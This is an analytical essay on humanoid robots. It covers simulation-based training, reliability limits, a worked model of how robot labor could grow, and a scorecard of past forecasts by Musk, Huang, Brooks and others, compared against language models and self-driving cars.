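Galbot's team had GPT-6 Astra convert first-person video into simulated scenes and movements for a humanoid to copy. In a kitchen with carefully calibrated cameras, the model reduced the average error in the scene's geometry from 36 millimeters to 25, and to 12 when it also had the objects' exact dimensions. A bottle a few centimeters out of place could make a grasp fail. With one of three videos of a person moving an apple, the simulated robot completed the whole task: it opened a pedal bin, dropped the apple in and let the lid close. With the other two, it lost the apple while lifting it.

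This is a long way from converting the world's video into training data, although the method can use footage that nobody recorded for robots.

AI models are also helping to build simulators. For the simulated apartment with the charred egg, coding agents placed everyday items around the rooms at their real sizes, and people reviewed the result. The simulation includes liquids, cloth and the heat that passes from burner to pan to food. Simulators are hard to check because someone has to compare them with real hinges, pans and fabrics, which takes equipment and time even if an AI model writes all the code. If a simulator models a hinge wrongly, a robot may open a door in simulation that it could not open in reality.

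Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, is more confident. He expects robots to follow the path of language models, trained first by large-scale imitation and then by reinforcement learning in simulation. He thinks the remaining research problem is to turn real scenes into simulations good enough for that second stage.

Skild's S1 shows how well training in simulation can work with a simple object. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that the model practiced drills based on human movements, then played more than 140 years (about 1.2 million hours) of simulated matches against itself before playing soccer on real robots. A ball is rigid and the robot only has to kick it, so soccer is closer to running than to folding laundry as a simulation problem.

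### Objections to the approach itself

Some prominent researchers think the whole approach is wrong. *Media Monitor* reports that Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, said at Davos in January 2026 that no company building humanoids had any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful. He argues that the methods that worked for language do not work for robots.

Taken literally, that claim now looks wrong. GEN-1.5 learned from broad pretraining, as language models do, and GPT-6.2 Astra is a language model. The narrower claim that these methods will not make robots useful has not been disproved. Nobody has yet shown a robot that does a wide range of paid work, and a model that fails all 11 attempts to insert a plug will not do so soon. LeCun has long favored world models, but they have not produced a generally useful robot either.

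Agility's Jonathan Hurst rejects the idea that more training data will solve the problem, and expects it to take ten years for robots to do useful work in homes. His objection fits precise work better than it fits working in unfamiliar rooms, where more varied data has steadily improved robots' performance. For precise work, the amount of data needed grows extremely fast as the tolerance shrinks, and practice on the robot has helped far more than extra demonstrations. Hurst's estimate is for useful work, which also requires a robot to be safe, affordable and reliable, so a breakthrough in ability could come much sooner without proving him wrong.

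Coding agents have had little effect on robotics so far, which is a good reason to doubt a sudden breakthrough. Robot companies can use the same agents as everyone else, yet by Playground's measure dedicated robot models are still improving at their old rate. If AI were already transforming robotics research, those models should be improving faster. They may still speed up, since a large robot model can take many months to train, and GEN-1.5 took over eight.

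### Long tasks, memory and reliability

Today's best robot demonstrations last a few minutes, while a person can spend hours assembling kitchen cabinets. Robots produce up to a terabyte of sensor data a day, so a model cannot keep all of it in memory. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence's most recent model has a memory of up to 15 minutes because it summarizes its observations as text. GEN-1.5's memory holds only 30 seconds, and showing it a demonstration uses up part of that.

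Language models have longer memories, but they also lose track of physical things. In one simulated test, GPT-6 Astra hung a pair of headphones on a stand, then went back to adjust an earcup and pulled them off. In the simulated apartment, it opened the refrigerator to store some milk, then moved on to the fruit and left the door open for almost eight minutes.

Théophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, is not worried about this. He thinks robot companies should concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes and leave long plans to general AI companies. Understanding AI doubts that short tasks and long plans can be separated so neatly, because people often change their plan after learning something from a small step. The definition above covers only short tasks, so poor memory would limit a general-purpose robot's value but would not prevent a breakthrough of that kind.

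Reliability is a more serious obstacle. A robot that succeeds at each task 59 percent of the time completes three in a row only 21 percent of the time. With an 83 percent success rate, it completes three in a row 57 percent of the time. To reach 99 percent on each task, it would have to cut its failures from 41 in 100 to 1. If failures fell with pretraining data as slowly as they did in Xiaomi's tests, this would take more than 200,000 times as much data.

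Practicing a specific task is a much easier way to make a robot reliable. GEN-1 reached 99 percent success on three tasks with about an hour of robot data for each, and other robots have become highly reliable after several hours of practice on one job. That is practical for a factory that needs ten tasks, but a household might need hundreds, in a home where furniture moves and new objects are often added. A jump in general ability could therefore be useful in factories well before it was useful in homes.

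### What would show up first

The earliest evidence of a jump would depend on where it came from. A jump from a new language model would be the easiest to spot, because outsiders can connect the model to their own robots as soon as it is on sale. People were posting demonstrations of GPT-6 Astra within about a week. The strongest evidence would be real robots handling dishes, laundry and plugs at speeds measured without stopping the clock. A higher benchmark average would mean less, since a model can gain many points on tasks that are mostly reasoning.

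If pretraining were giving robots general ability, companies would no longer need to train them for each new object. In May 2026, Understanding AI's reporter watched a Galbot robot move boxes in a pharmacy warehouse. Whenever the warehouse added a product, the company had to spend five minutes training the robot to pick it up. A robot with general ability would not need that training. In laboratories, a similar sign would be robots succeeding more than 90 percent of the time after a single demonstration, on tasks chosen by someone outside the company.

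If AI were transforming the research, dedicated robot models would improve faster than their two-year trend. Robots trained in simulation would also start to handle real cloth, food and cables, which simulators have so far reproduced badly. Holson's second list of chores would be a convenient check on any of these routes, because he published it in January 2026 and did not tailor it to any later model. A sudden jump would mean one model doing most of the chores within a few months, in other people's homes, whereas one laboratory solving a single chore after weeks of practice would be ordinary progress.

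## Forecasts, and how fast and slow parts combine

A sudden gain in ability could reach every robot in service within days, but it would not add a single robot to the fleet. The amount of work robots do depends on both:

W = N · H · v · s

W is the work robots do in a year, measured in hours of human labor. N is the number of robots in service, H is the hours each works in a year, v is its speed relative to a person, and s is the share of the tasks around it that it can do.

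### What software can multiply

Makers will have built about 75,000 humanoids by the end of 2026. If each worked 2,000 hours a year at half a person's speed and could do one task in ten, together they would do 7.5 million hours of work a year, the same as 3,750 full-time workers. This estimate is generous, because most humanoids now entertain people or record training data.

The four terms multiply, so their growth rates add when measured in doublings per year. If the fleet doubles every year and v · s doubles every 20 months, as Tesla's driving horizon did, robot labor grows by 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every seven and a half months.

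Better software mainly raises v and s. If an update brought these robots up to a person's speed and let them do half the tasks instead of a tenth, the same 75,000 machines would do the work of 37,500 people.

These gains are limited. A robot that works as fast as a person and can do everything has a v · s of 1, which is 20 times the starting value. Working 20 hours every day instead of 2,000 hours a year multiplies its output by another 3.65. With both improvements, today's fleet would do the work of about 274,000 people, or one for every 13,000 workers in the world. Robots might eventually work faster than people, but they are still slower at nearly everything they do with their hands.

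The number of robots has no ceiling nearby. If companies ship about 50,000 humanoids this year and output doubles every year, it reaches 10 million a year after

log₂(10,000,000 / 50,000) = 7.6 years

A tenfold software gain is worth log₂ 10, or 3.3, of those doublings.

The formula suits a home robot better than a factory robot. A factory buys a robot for a job it can already do, so s starts close to 1 for that job. Wider ability then brings in more customers. Understanding AI describes the current market as a narrow window of jobs that vary too much for ordinary automation but not too much for today's AI. A large share of humanoid deployments involve just four types of work: picking and placing fairly rigid objects, turning packages the right way up, packing boxes and folding clothes.

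### Which assumption matters most

Suppose the goal is for robots to do as much work as 10 million full-time workers. The time this takes is

T = d · log₂(W₁ / (W₀ · G))

where d is the time the fleet takes to double, W₀ is the work robots do now, W₁ is the goal, and G is the total gain from better software and longer hours. The table starts from the 3,750 workers above and changes one assumption at a time.

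| Assumption | Years to reach the goal |
|---|---|
| Fleet doubles every year, software gains tenfold | 8.1 |
| No software gain | 11.4 |
| Software gains 20-fold, the ceiling | 7.1 |
| Robots also work 7,300 hours a year instead of 2,000 | 6.2 |
| Robots can do 2 percent of tasks at the start, not 10 | 10.4 |
| Fleet doubles every 6 months | 4.0 |
| Fleet doubles every 15 months | 10.1 |
| Fleet doubles every 2 years | 16.1 |

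The fleet's doubling time matters most because it multiplies everything else. The other assumptions are inside the logarithm, so a factor-of-two error in any of them moves the date by only one doubling time. Six months is roughly the doubling time over the past year, and 15 months is the one that IDC's forecast for 2030 implies. In the first row, the fleet reaches about 20 million robots and makers build about 10 million a year.

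In this calculation, the date of the software gain has little effect on when the goal is reached. A tenfold jump leads to the goal in about eight years whether it comes in 2027 or 2033, although the earlier jump produces far more work in the meantime.

A jump would also change how fast companies build robots. If the tenfold gain persuaded them to double the fleet every six months instead of every year, the wait would shrink from 11.4 years to about four. The jump alone would save a little over three years, and faster production would save another four. Without better software, though, the fleet would probably stop doubling every year well before 2034, because shows, research and data collection will not absorb millions of robots.

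### Forecasts that have come due

Elon Musk has made more dated forecasts than anyone else in the industry, nearly all about Tesla's Optimus. The table draws on Morris (2024), Electrek (2026) and The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled*. The forecast by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, comes from *Media Monitor*.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
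|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024: Optimus at work in Tesla's factories | End of 2024 | Missed |
| Musk, June 2024: "a thousand to a couple thousand" robots working in the factories | 2025 | Over 1,000 there by January 2026, collecting training data |
| Musk, July 2024: "genuinely useful" robots inside Tesla | 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, January 2025: about 10,000 built, with several thousand doing useful things | End of 2025 | Missed |
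| Musk, January 2025: 50,000 to 100,000 robots | 2026 | Tesla now gives no number |
| Huang, January 2026: humanoids match human-level ability | 2026 | Not met, with under four weeks left |

In January 2026 Musk acknowledged that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories, according to Electrek and The Next Web. *Media Monitor* reported instead that Musk said some of the robots were doing simple tasks. By either account, the forecast of several thousand useful robots failed.

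The 2026 target looks equally out of reach. Even its lower end is more than all the world's makers shipped in the first nine months of the year. Tesla reduced its own goal to starting production, and Musk told investors that it was "impossible to predict" how fast output would rise, as Electrek reported. Tesla still expected more than $25 billion in capital spending this year, part of it for Optimus production, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk Just Told Investors to Be (Really) Patient With Optimus* (2026).

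Whether Huang's forecast comes true depends on what counts as "human-level". Humanoids can now outrun every human, but the best model in the Ember-0 test of real robot arms failed more than half its attempts. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips, so it gains from such optimism.

A couple of companies also announced that they would start putting robots into homes by the end of 2026. Understanding AI expected these deployments to be limited and in some cases to rely heavily on teleoperation. In October, 1X's Neo still needed a remote operator for most tasks, according to *Media Monitor*. A company could therefore meet the deadline with a robot that a person mostly controls remotely.

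Bettors were more cautious than the executives. In June, prices on the betting site Polymarket implied a 15 percent chance of a consumer release of Optimus by the end of 2026. Bettors had evidently learned to discount Musk's dates, but their forecast is a weak measure of robot progress because it covers only one company's product and doesn't measure what that product can do.

### Forecasts for 2027 and later

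Musk now expects Optimus to be useful outside Tesla "sometime next year," according to TechRepublic's *Tesla Optimus Robot Launch Timeline Targets 2027 Scale* (2026), published in April. He has also suggested that public sales could begin by the end of 2027. In 2025 he said he would be "shocked" if Tesla was not making 100,000 Optimus robots a month within five years. That is 1.2 million a year, more than twice IDC's 2030 forecast for all manufacturers worldwide.

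The investment bank Morgan Stanley projects nearly a billion humanoids by 2050, in a market worth more than $5 trillion. Growing from 75,000 to a billion takes 13.7 doublings. Over 24 years, that is one doubling every 21 months, or growth of about 49 percent a year, much slower than shipments are growing now.

The projection is bold because the growth has to last so long. If each robot worked for five years, a fleet of a billion would need 200 million new robots a year, more than twice the number of vehicles car makers build. Even with a ten-year life, it would need 100 million.

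Many forecasts of advanced AI cover this stage only briefly. Steve Newman, who writes about the pace of AI, describes a widespread belief in San Francisco that AI in data centers will soon take over intellectual work and humanoids will soon take over the rest. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) separates the two, arguing that almost all the visible progress has been in work that a computer can do alone and that nobody outside the robot companies can try a robot the way anyone can try ChatGPT. Two days after his post appeared on September 1, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and people with cheap robot arms could try robots in this way, though only slowly and on simple tasks.

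In the boldest version of the belief, robots will build more robots and set off explosive economic growth. The formula gives a rough idea of how fast the number of robots could grow. Agility's materials cost $125,000 per robot. If all of that were ultimately wages at $30 an hour, one robot would take about 4,200 hours of labor to make, plus 100 hours of assembly. A robot working 7,300 hours a year at human speed could do that work in seven months. A fleet that put all its labor into copying itself would then double about every five months.

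That is only slightly faster than shipments have grown over the past year. But the calculation assumes that every robot can do every job in the supply chain, from refining metal to grinding roller screws, and it leaves out the labor needed to build the mines, factories and power plants. Cheaper robots would take less labor to build, so their number would double faster. The calculation doesn't rule out explosive growth, but it shows that such growth couldn't start until v and s were near their ceilings in the jobs that are hardest for robots.

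Rodney Brooks, the most prominent forecaster of slow progress, argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people mix up stages that move at different speeds. A research idea takes 10 to 20 years to produce solid laboratory demonstrations. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes even longer. Reshaping the economy has taken over 50 years of large-scale use.

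ChatGPT spread far faster than that, but its users already owned the phones and computers it ran on, and hardly anyone owns a humanoid.

Brooks has reason to expect slow progress on robots for the home. One of his companies put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and he knows of no laboratory demonstration yet of a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. In 2018 he predicted that robots able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would come no earlier than 2028. He now considers that prediction safe, because nobody has reliably demonstrated even one of those tasks.

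### How forecasters did on language models

Language models mostly beat the forecasts. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| What people predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
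| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80 percent success (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| An unsolved problem of Millennium Prize difficulty (median of a survey of AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

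The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better. The heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

Todd attributes part of his error to misreading low scores. On a steady curve of this kind, a rise from 2 percent to 4 is as large a step as one from 10 percent to 20, although it looks trivial. People judging robots could make the same mistake, because many robot scores on difficult tasks are still low.

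Forecasters did better in some other evaluations. When Epoch AI checked predictions for 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. The clear miss was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters expected 62 percent and AI reached 82. The blog Planned Obsolescence, however, concluded that progress in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* examined a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their forecasts "just right" at the broadest level.

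That average does not show that the experts got the order of two tasks wrong. They expected AI to fold laundry before it could write high school essays, but by 2023 it was writing the essays and could not fold laundry.

Forecasts of economic effects were also more accurate than forecasts of the models' abilities. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but the models improved much faster than they predicted.

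### How forecasters did on self-driving cars

Most forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive were too optimistic. In 2015 Chris Urmson hoped they would arrive within about four and a half years, so that his son would never need a license. According to Understanding AI, Ford promised in 2016 to mass-produce cars with no steering wheel by 2021. The same year Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years, and that by 2025 owning a car would "go the way of the DVD." None of this had happened by 2026, although Waymo had robotaxis in 11 cities by then.

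The technology was old by then. Brooks watched a presentation of a self-driving car on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and he rode in one of Google's on a freeway in 2012. Martial Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, said on the podcast Automated that the basic technology had been ready for quite some time, and that turning it into something people could validate had taken a long time.

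Waymo's cars also still rely on several groups of people who can step in, including gig workers who close doors passengers have left open. In May 2026 the company pulled back from driving on freeways after safety incidents.

Waymo is a useful check on the labor formula. Its cars travel at roughly the speed of human drivers, can work long days and handle most trips inside their service areas, so the terms that depend on software and working hours are already high. The remaining terms are the number of cars and the number of places they serve. By Brooks's count, Waymo served five major cities in 2025. It now serves 11, so the number has about doubled in a year. At that pace it would reach 50 in late 2028, which fits Brooks's 2018 prediction that driverless taxis would not be in 50 of the largest American cities before 2028.

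### Which record humanoids resemble

Some well-known forecasts of humanoids' abilities have been too slow. For example, robots did most of the chores in Benjie Holson's forecast more than a year before he expected. Forecasts of investment and output were too low as well. State of AI predicted that investment would trail off, and its *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* explains the mistake. Investment roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $3 billion in 2025, and the robot maker Figure reached a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its value 19 months earlier. Morgan Stanley's forecast of Chinese sales also looks too low.

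Forecasts of when humanoid robots would do useful work have been far too early. Agility planned to make thousands of robots in 2025 and sold about seven, and the thousands of useful robots Tesla forecast never appeared. These delays are longer than Todd's finding about company leaders allows for. In April 2024 Musk expected Optimus to be working in Tesla's factories within eight months. Todd's worst case, in which things take three times as long as leaders predict, would have put that at April 2026. In summer 2026 Musk was still telling investors that the robot needed at least human-level dexterity.

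So forecasts of what humanoids can do in tests look like those for language models, while forecasts of their paid work look like those for self-driving cars. State of AI similarly concludes from its own mistake that forecasters have to specify whether they are predicting technical ability, repeated deployment, cost per unit or investors' appetite.

Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, who both work on robot learning, wrote that learning for robot manipulation "feels like it felt in 2015 in self-driving cars." At that time, dozens of startups had impressive demos and seemed a few years from solving the problem. Watkins works on the approach himself. He leads foundation-model development at the RAI Institute and a 30-person team that is building one of the field's largest sets of demonstrations, according to Lehigh University's *Q&A with sports professionals*.

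Tellex and Watkins also say that "there is a real breakthrough," because robots now routinely fold shirts, which seemed basically impossible five years ago. But in *Why Robotics Is a Pre-Paradigm Field* (2026), they borrow Thomas Kuhn's idea that a science matures when researchers converge on one organizing principle, as chemistry did with the periodic table. They think robotics has not found its own. Vedder disagrees because he thinks the recipe that worked for language models will work for robots too.

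Robots are harder than self-driving cars for several reasons. Robotiq, which makes robot grippers, points out that people were already driving billions of miles that companies could record. Car makers also knew how to build the vehicle. Conventional automation has already taken most of the individual jobs that justify a large training effort, leaving the harder ones to robots that learn. And the purchase price of a robot has historically been well under half the total cost of deploying it.

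Other differences favor robots. Their developers can reuse methods that the car companies had to invent, such as putting fixed safety limits around a learned model, or running a fleet with remote help and software updates. They can also use language models that understand instructions and write code, which nobody had in 2015.

Most importantly, a robot's mistake is less likely to kill somebody than a self-driving car's. A humanoid that drops one package in a hundred can still earn money in a warehouse, but a car that crashed on one trip in a hundred could not carry passengers. Companies can therefore start selling robots that are much less reliable than Waymo's cars had to be.

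That advantage shrinks in a home. A warehouse operator can keep people away from the robot and have a technician nearby, but a family lives in the same rooms as the robot, and a 60-kilogram humanoid could seriously injure or kill a toddler if it fell on one.
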